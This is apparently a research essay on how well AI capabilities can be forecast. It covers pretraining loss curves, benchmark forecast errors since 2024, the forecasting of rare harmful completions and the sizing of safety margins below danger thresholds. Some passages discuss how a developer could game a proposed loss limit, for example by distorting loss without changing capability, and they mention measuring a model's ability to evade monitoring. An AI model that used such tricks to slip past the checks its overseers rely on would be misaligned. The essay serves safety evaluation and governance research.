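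OpenAI's chart fits this account. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. The break also looks smaller when the improvement is averaged over the whole period. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model at 0.76, roughly three and a half years later. That is a little over 0.04 a year, about twice METR's old slope and little more than a quarter of its new one.

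If the delay explains the break, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and extending the new slope would be as much of a mistake as extending the old one. But Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. Loss might then fall even faster. The chart can't show which will happen, because under both accounts loss falls just as steeply in 2026.

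The break might also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that such an artefact explains the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and says OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If it didn't, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was, because a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. That could make the old slope too flat and exaggerate the ratio of 7.1, but OpenAI changed the tokenizer in 2024, so the change can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

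Anthropic's figures are evidence against attributing the faster fall in loss to OpenAI's dataset alone. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, and according to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR attributed part of this difference to the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The same pattern would be expected if the long delay in pretraining was specific to OpenAI.

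### Why capability scores did not speed up as well

If loss measures general intelligence, a sevenfold speed-up should show up in what models can do. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at the corresponding time in ECI or in its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index.

In a research note on 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested why a benchmark index can rise steadily while pretraining loss falls unevenly. METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they spend reasoning before they answer. A developer can improve this skill, and so raise benchmark scores, with little change in pretraining loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect progress in both pretraining and the use of output. Suppose an index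 rises by 15 points a year. Better use of output might account for 13 of those points in one year but only 5 in a later year, with better pretraining accounting for the rest. Loss would then fall much faster in the later year, even though the index rose by the same amount.

The opposite mismatch occurred when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April of that year, and METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Nostalgebraist observed that the ECI acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The loss of those models was almost flat at the time. Anyone relying on loss would have had no warning of the 2024 acceleration, and would have expected one in 2026 that doesn't appear in the indices.

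Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a result consistent with METR's suggestion. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions, so it may not have sped up progress there. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change of pace. A better test of METR's idea would give every model the same fixed number of output tokens. If the idea is right, scores under that limit should have risen faster since February 2026.

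The indices may also be misleading, since equal increases in score need not represent equal gains in ability. Pachocki could reasonably reply that the new mathematical results are a better sign of what changed in 2026 than an average of existing tests. That would defend the use of loss as a measure of general progress, but developers still could not use it to predict which abilities to expect.

### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

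Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. Kaplan also compared loss with AECI scores. In one of his examples, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal loss but AECI scores from 130 to 140. oaoage gives the corresponding figures for four OpenAI models.

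| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o, although their losses differed by only 0.002. At the roughly 15 points a year that Anthropic's models gained before October 2025, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. Ranking the models by loss would also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points less than o3, because OpenAI had trained o3 extensively with reinforcement learning to reason through problems.

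These figures allow a rough test of how well an exact loss forecast would predict capability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and a score 10 points higher. A straight line through those two models would give a forecast of 127.7 at o3's exact loss. o3 actually scored 149, so the forecast would be about 21 points too low even with no error in the loss. Two models are far too few to establish a real relation between loss and ability, but a different line would not help much, because any smooth line through GPT-4o's result has to pass close to 127 at o3's loss.

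The forecaster could add an allowance for reinforcement learning. o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points more, so adding 15.5 points to the forecast for o3 gives about 143. That reduces the underprediction from 21 points to 6. The allowance is still too small because OpenAI's methods improved between o1 and o3. The forecaster would have had to predict how much larger the gain from reinforcement learning would be for o3, which could not be estimated from the loss.

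Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, as its lower loss would suggest. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an unreleased model that Anthropic had in November 2026. Its loss was much lower than that of earlier models, and it scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A large fall in loss is therefore good reason to expect a more capable model, although post-training may have supplied part of the gain in this case too. But a model can also be much more capable when its loss has barely changed.

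### Loss as a limit on development

Kaplan has three objections to using loss as a limit. The most direct, which follows from the table above, is that a developer could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

He also objects that a developer can change the loss without changing the model's abilities much. oaoage summarises this as a point about how companies set up training and format the evaluation. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprisal of 1,200. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,500 tokens, the loss is 0.8 per token, but if another's cuts it into 1,750, the loss is about 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that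 adjusting for this is not hard. They are right if the comparison is honest, because dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that assigns no probability to the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but could miss subtler ones. An auditor might also struggle to say what counts as cheating if a company had switched from next-token prediction to another training objective. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while hardly hurting its useful abilities. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Such tricks matter much less when a company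 makes forecasts for its own use, because it gains nothing by deceiving itself about its own model.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In a summary, Lorica mentions the alignment problems that reinforcement learning brings. Developers would have a reason to get as much as possible from it, and they could meanwhile find better pretraining methods to use once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build even more capable ones without anyone breaking the limit.

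Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal. They think it would slow development, that a third party could prepare a shared dataset, and that companies could add limits on reinforcement learning later. Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss, but this doesn't trouble them much because they want AI progress to slow down now anyway. Someone who shares that aim can support a limit on loss without believing that loss predicts which abilities will appear. But a developer who wants to use a loss forecast to justify continuing must show that the finished model will lack certain abilities, which requires knowing how loss relates to ability.

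Kaplan proposes tracking several measures instead of one. oaoage lists a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. The proposal answers Mowshowitz's complaint a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a specific measure. It has a clear advantage for safety because two of the three measures are close to harms that can occur before release, and all three can reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. But they are harder to forecast than loss, so they are better suited to assessing an existing model than to predicting a future one. Anthropic can draw a scaling curve for loss from small runs, whereas METR's attempt to measure the effect of AI on Anthropic's research took eleven weeks and left a wide range of plausible answers.

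### What an exact loss forecast would leave unknown

Suppose a developer knows before training that its next model will finish pretraining with a loss of exactly 0.70. The developer wants to know whether the model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The developer knows that the pretrained model will predict held-out code better than any earlier model, but it can infer little from this about the model's abilities in biology. If it removed research papers on viruses from the training data, the model might know far less about making a pathogen, while its loss on a company's own software would hardly change. Adding more of those papers could increase that knowledge, again with little change in the loss. The developer would learn more by measuring the loss on experts' written solutions to biological problems, as Patel and colleagues suggest for other hard tasks.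 But somebody would still have to establish how low that loss must be before a model can give competent help.

The developer also doesn't know how much post-training will add. If the developer has no separate forecast for reinforcement learning, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests an uncertainty of about 20 points on AECI. If the model was forecast to finish 10 points below the danger threshold, even an exact loss forecast would not be enough to justify continuing. The finished model may also do better when a user lets it reason for longer, and Pachocki says that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss.

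A loss forecast is still useful when a checkpoint's loss falls well below it. The pretrained model is then probably stronger than expected, and the developer has good reason to test it sooner than planned. A loss that matches the forecast is much weaker evidence that the model has no unexpected capabilities. A developer that tested only when loss changed would have tested GPT-4o and then seen no reason to test o3.

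## Whether forecasts tend to miss on the low side

A developer whose past forecasts missed by an average of 5 points needs to know whether its models came out stronger or weaker than expected. If most of the errors were underpredictions, it needs a larger margin below the danger threshold than the average error suggests. Since 2024, forecasts of the best models' abilities have been too low more often than too high. But most of the scored forecasts came from people outside the developers, and many of the low ones missed for the same reason.

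### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which was announced nine days later, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, which is less than a month of progress and within the error bars.

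The size of the jump is uncertain. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that the model's error bars were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. A later model, Mythos 5, scored 161.3 with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. If the score for Mythos Preview was about as uncertain, Mythos Preview was between 2 and 10 points above the line.

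Estimates also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview only a few weeks ahead on cybersecurity, and a month or two ahead on many other benchmarks. Either way, a company relying on the trend would have underestimated Mythos Preview's cyberattack abilities, but it would have had far less time to correct the mistake if Epoch AI is right.

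Of the five models since Opus 4.6 that Anthropic has compared with the old trend line, none was clearly below it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the line, while Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it, with Opus 5 scoring 162.1. But these models come from one company within a short period and presumably share many methods, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Anthropic also leaves out models that don't advance its frontier when it calculates how much its pace has changed, so Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had no effect on that calculation.

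### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasts that people wrote down in advance are a fairer test than Anthropic's line, which nobody had published as a forecast for Mythos Preview. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting the best models' test scores. Two predict the score directly from training computation or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either a common factor in many benchmark scores or a rating based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, and use that to predict the score.

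In backtests on 38 models, the forecasting methods that used a general measure of ability worked better with release dates than with training computation. Release dates may also reflect improvements in method, which training computation does not capture. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used only the method that predicts a chatbot rating from the release date, then a test score from that rating. Its typical error in the backtests was 9.5 percentage points, though some test periods were as short as two months.

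They made separate forecasts for different amounts of elicitation, which greatly affects how well agents perform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, with a simple set of tools and 62% with the best public setup. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best setups.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares the median answers with the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for the best setups. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems on which human experts score 1, Pimpale and colleagues only forecast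 the score for setups with little elicitation.

| Test | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
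| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey medians were close on two tests, too low on two, and too high on one, which is a modest tilt towards underprediction. Both sets of forecasts overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench, where the errors were largest. On the S-shaped scale of ability, the trend forecast was about 0.46 units too high for SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 units too low for Cybench. Cybench is also the closest of the five tests to a dangerous capability.

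The trend forecast for RE-Bench did worse than the survey. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 1 around December 2026, about a year later than it did, although the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The actual date fell within their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. But the interval extended more than six years after the expected date and only sixteen months before it. Their ranges for the other tests were also longer on the late side, but a developer concerned about a danger threshold most needs to know how early it might arrive.

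The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its assessment of its models' ability to help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this alone doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong. Their written reasons are more informative. Many correctly argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, but they did not expect models to give novices meaningful help, which would also meet the standard for a "high" rating. Epoch AI notes that in another study, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much models would help.

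These respondents were mostly right about tests of software and mathematics, but not about when a company would decide that its models had become dangerous in biology.

### Forecasts for 2026

The underpredictions grew in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

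Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still far too low on two tests. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score was 53% by the end of 2025. For three of his other forecasts, the outcome was within the range he had given.

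The forecast that was too late by the most years was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

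A forecast of METR's 80% time horizon was harder to score. That horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, so it is shorter than the 50% horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best published figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

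On 8 May, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Todd writes that most people had expected 3 hours by the end of the year and that AI reached this in April. That is true of the public's median forecast, but Mythos Preview was 24 minutes short of the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours. Closing that gap would take only about three weeks if the 80% horizon doubles every four months, as the 50% horizon has done recently.

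The superforecasters appear to have expected a much slower pace. An increase from 1.5 to 3.5 hours between late April and the end of December is 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months. Doubling every four months would have turned 1.5 hours into about 6.4 by the end of the year, and Todd had predicted about 6.

The 80% horizon also depends on the curve that METR fits to its results. For models that were recent in March 2026, reasonable alternatives to the usual curve raised the horizon by as much as 100%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If the same were true of Mythos Preview, its horizon could be as long as 6.2 hours, far beyond every group's median. Anyone scoring the superforecasters would therefore have to choose a curve first.

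### Forecasts that were too high

Company leaders made some of the clearest overpredictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found that four had failed. Three of the four came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk of xAI that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website is anonymous and chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so its results can't show how often company leaders are wrong in general.

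Todd judges the leaders more favorably, suggesting that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. That is up to three times the stated period, but the superforecasters' errors on mathematics and programming tests were larger. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

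Forecasters who expect AI to transform the world very soon have sometimes overshot too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an exceptionally fast rise in AI capabilities. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's creators at AI Futures Project, reports that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in their original graph. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the model they had at the time. In the 2025 survey, one member of the group did worst, relative to other forecasters, on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case by overestimating progress, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Todd puts overall progress at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

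Some models have also disappointed people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote about the disappointment that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5. They have long argued that AI will change society gradually, but they warned that anyone persuaded of this by GPT-5 might have misunderstood their argument. Disappointment is difficult to count as a forecast error unless people had said what score they expected, and the same is true of much of the surprise at stronger models.

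The direction of the errors also depends on what people forecast. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, studied an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing and research output and, to a lesser extent, the economic effects. Economic forecasts have since been too low. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's respondents overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

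Superforecasters sometimes do as well as experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored answers that 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Most skills that help people forecast wars and elections probably help with AI too, but superforecasters may rely more on long-run rates of change, which is a disadvantage when the rate has just risen.

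### Why most of the errors were low

The shift to reasoning models in late 2024 explains more of the errors than anything else. Anyone who extended a trend from earlier models was likely to predict too little progress in programming and mathematics. Pimpale and colleagues, who had fitted almost all their predictions to models that improved mainly through pretraining, warned in advance that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

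In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this explanation by comparing eight kinds of trend curve. It fitted each curve to the early scores in a series, used it to predict later ones, then added another result and repeated the process. It mainly compared the errors over the following six months. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and older models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line through all the models since 2023 did worse on those three measures but best on the fourth, WeirdML V2.

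Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine exactly how fast progress was accelerating. The test also favoured such curves because almost all the results they had to predict came from a period when progress sped up. In a period of steady progress, forecasts based on them might have been too high. And nobody could have drawn Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models in the summer of 2024, because companies had not yet released any.

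If the change of method is the main cause, the many low forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. Forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench and time horizons all covered the same period, and one development sped up progress on several of these measures. A developer can't conclude from ten low forecasts in 2025 and 2026 that nine of its next ten will also be low.

Slow updating made the errors worse. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old and new rates. This is reasonable when both outcomes are plausible, and his predictions would have been too high if progress had slowed. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts became more accurate. The superforecasters' predictions implied a doubling every seven months, which suggests that others were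 still hedging, or relying on the older trend, in the spring of 2026.

Todd also says that he misread low scores, where each point represents more progress than in the middle of the scale. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and expects another 2 points the following year will guess too low. Near the top of a test, the same straight-line extrapolation gives predictions that are too high. The survey for 2025 loosely fits this pattern. Its respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55–72%, and underestimated Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%. Five tests are too few to establish a rule, but models often start near the bottom of tests for the most dangerous abilities, where this mistake makes forecasts too low.

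Some people expected reported Cybench scores to be low because they thought companies would withhold high scores on a cybersecurity test to avoid scrutiny. A developer forecasting its own model doesn't have to guess what it will publish.

Size may explain much of the jump to Mythos Preview. Leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new class larger than Opus, and the next two Opus models returned to the earlier trend. But Opus 5 later matched Mythos 5, so an Opus model could also rise above the trend, perhaps because Anthropic had improved its methods or used larger models to help train it. A jump caused by size alone should happen once each time a company moves to a larger class, while better methods can raise the scores of every later model.

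AI's contribution to research is the most worrying explanation, because it would make forecasts based on past progress increasingly too low. In April 2026, Anthropic rejected this explanation for Mythos Preview. Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them little significant help. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview itself made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress. When the company checked early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind.

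Anthropic acknowledged that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public. Its account is still consistent with METR's later view that AI caused most of the acceleration by November 2026 but mattered less in late 2025. If that view is right, AI-driven acceleration explains little of the Mythos Preview jump but could explain a growing share of the errors in forecasts for models now in training.

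People also remember surprises better than accurate forecasts. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review, finds that AI had already exceeded a predicted limit on how well it would play video games that year by June, when Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Such stories are much easier to find than ones about models that scored as expected. Selective memory can't explain the results of the 2025 survey or the expert panel, because the organisers chose the questions before they knew the answers. But it does make the overall record look more one-sided than those results suggest.

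### What a developer knows that outsiders don't

Someone who extends a trend by date has to guess what companies will build and when they will release it. A developer forecasting its own training run knows the model's size, data and methods, and can test small versions. So some of the underpredictions above may not have surprised the developers, just as OpenAI's staff may have foreseen the faster fall in its loss in 2026.

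An outsider can be badly wrong about a model whose developer made a fairly good forecast. Suppose that computation accounted for half of Anthropic's usual gain of 13.6 points a year, and that the company usually quadrupled its computation each year. Each doubling would then have added 3.4 points. If Mythos Preview used twice as much computation as that growth implied for its release date, Anthropic would have expected it to score 3.4 points above the trend line. Its forecast would have been only 2.4 points too low, while an outsider relying on the trend line would have been 5.8 points too low. These figures are invented, apart from the 13.6 and the 5.8.

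A developer also knows when it has changed its methods. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best predictions required knowing whether the next model would be a reasoning model, which its developer would know long before release. This knowledge is less useful for the first model of a new kind, because the staff know that the old trend may not apply but can't estimate the difference from an earlier full-sized model of that kind.

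Developers' own published forecasts have missed in both directions. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was too high on the easiest group of programming problems, and Meta's for Llama 3 was slightly too low on a science test. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores that were clearly too low on both versions of that science test. All these forecasts concerned pretraining, so they can't show what usually happens when a developer adds large amounts of reinforcement learning.

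More recent internal forecasts would be better evidence. Outsiders can't score the ones Anthropic gave METR, because the company redacted them from the public report. The AECI sections of the system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 5 compare the finished models with a trend line instead of a forecast Anthropic made before training. They show that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but not whether it surprised the people who built it.

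Company leaders' public predictions are a poor substitute. Theirs were the predictions that tended to be too high, which could mean that inside information removes the tendency to underpredict. But leaders may also predict high to impress customers and investors. And whether AI agents join the workforce depends on employers as well as on models, so a prediction that they will is weak evidence of how accurately the same company forecasts a test score.

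A developer should therefore give more weight to the direction of its own past errors than to the direction of outsiders' errors. If it has only a few past forecasts, or is trying a new method or a much larger model than before, it should assume its forecast is more likely to be too low than too high. The errors since 2024 justify that assumption for such runs, but not for a routine run that repeats a familiar method.

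### A forecasting method with a known bias

Researchers can sometimes trace the direction of an error to the forecasting method. They have done so for the related problem of predicting how often a finished model will fail once very many people use it. A developer might test a model on 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions and see it refuse every time, yet the model might comply with one of the next 100,000.

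Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from how close the model comes to failing. For each request, they find the probability p that the model produces the harmful answer, even if p is very small, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a greater risk. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

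log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S is the share of requests that score above ψ. If the line also fits rarer requests, a developer can extend it to estimate the highest score among 100,000 requests.

Suppose one request in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Those scores correspond to a 0.06% and a 1.1% probability of a harmful answer. Each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 0.5, so the line gives −0.5 for one request in 100,000. At that score, a model that almost always refused during testing would have a 19% chance of complying with the worst request after release.

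Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Whether forecasts were usually too high or too low depended on the method. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

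Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the method tends to predict too much risk. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test requests as a one-in-1,001 request. That request's actual rarity varies between test sets, and on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. The method therefore overestimates how often such high scores occur, which makes the line rise too quickly. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper with a similar analysis, calls this the "safety-favorable direction" because it leads a developer to take too much care instead of too little.

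The bias can reverse if the test set lacks a rare type of request. For example, one request in 20,000 might use an unusual format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests would have a 5% chance of including one, while 100,000 real requests would include about five. The forecast would still be 19%, although the true figure for the worst request would be 90%.

Forecasts were also too low for real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum took user requests marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They underestimated it for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A missing type of request may not be the whole explanation, because risk can also rise faster than a straight line among rare requests, which makes forecasts too low as well.

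Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a simulated release, then trained the model so that the test would more accurately forecast its behavior in the release, while discouraging changes that would increase risk. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare failures, or of something similar enough for the improvement to carry over.

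These forecasts concern the failures of a finished model, so their error rates can't be applied to a model still in training. But the effect of leaving out a type of test probably carries over. For example, if a developer's biology tests cover only written questions, its forecast of those scores may be accurate or even too high, while the model becomes much better than expected at guiding someone through laboratory work. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when scores on common tasks carry little information about scores on rare tasks, no forecaster can predict the latter from the common tasks alone.

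## How large the margin must be, and whether it exists

A developer must decide how large a chance of crossing the danger threshold it will accept before it can turn its past forecast errors into a margin. The acceptable chance depends on what would be lost by pausing and how much harm the model might do if it crossed the threshold before stronger safeguards were ready.

### The chance of crossing that a developer can accept

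Let C be the cost of pausing long enough to install stronger safeguards, and L the average loss if the model crosses the threshold without them. L is an average because a model can cross the threshold and still do no harm. If each crossing without those safeguards had a 2% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, L would be $10 billion.

A developer that pauses pays C whatever the model would have been able to do. A developer that continues pays L only if the model crosses the threshold. If the chance of that is p, the expected loss is p × L, and continuing is the cheaper choice only when

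p × L < C, which means p < C/L

With invented amounts of $100 million for the cost of the pause and $10 billion for L, the developer should continue only if the chance of crossing is below 1%. A fruit grower can use the same rule with a weather forecast, protecting the orchard if the chance of frost is greater than the cost of protection divided by the value of the crop.

The rule applies to a single decision, but developers make many. A company that accepted a 1% chance of an unprepared crossing at each of ten decisions in a year would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. To keep the yearly chance near 1%, it could accept only about 0.1% at each decision.

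### Turning past errors into a margin

To calculate the margin, the developer needs its average forecast error, b, which is positive if its models usually turn out stronger than forecast. It also needs two standard deviations, s for the spread of its errors around that average and t for the uncertainty in its estimate of the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within s of the average.

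The model crosses the threshold if it beats its forecast by more than the estimated distance, after allowing for any mistake about where the threshold is. If both kinds of error follow bell curves and are independent, their combined spread is √(s² + t²), and

required margin = b + z × √(s² + t²)

The number z depends on the chance the developer accepts. It is 1.28 for a 10% chance, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

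Structural engineers similarly treat both the load on a beam and its strength as uncertain, and calculate the chance that the load will exceed the strength. Here the model's ability corresponds to the load and the danger threshold to the strength. But engineers can load sample beams until they break, while a developer can't find a danger threshold by letting models cause disasters. An older engineering method is to apply a safety factor, making a structure several times as strong as the expected load requires. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was a safety factor.

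Raman and colleagues, who draw on risk assessment in aviation, nuclear energy and other industries, describe two ways to compare a test result with a threshold. A developer can check whether its central estimate is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the estimate is unbiased, the chance that the model is over the threshold is almost 50% when the central estimate is just below it, and about 2.5% when the upper end of a 95% interval is just below it.

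Suppose a developer could place its danger threshold on the AECI scale, and its forecasts had a spread of 3 points. If it knew the threshold exactly and its forecasts had no bias, keeping the chance of crossing to 1% would require a margin of 2.33 × 3, or 7.0 points. If its estimate of the threshold were uncertain by 4 points, the combined spread would be 5 points and the margin 11.6. If models also came out 2 points stronger than forecast on average, the margin would be 13.6 points.

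All three inputs are assumptions. The spread of 3 is plausible and may be low, because measuring a finished model already involves an error of about that size. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos 5 was about 8 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 from measurement alone. Intervals on the public index, ECI, are sometimes wider. Epoch AI gives 129.9 to 138.7 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 124.3 to 136.9 for an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The assumed uncertainty of 4 points in the threshold has much less support, since nobody has published an estimate of it.

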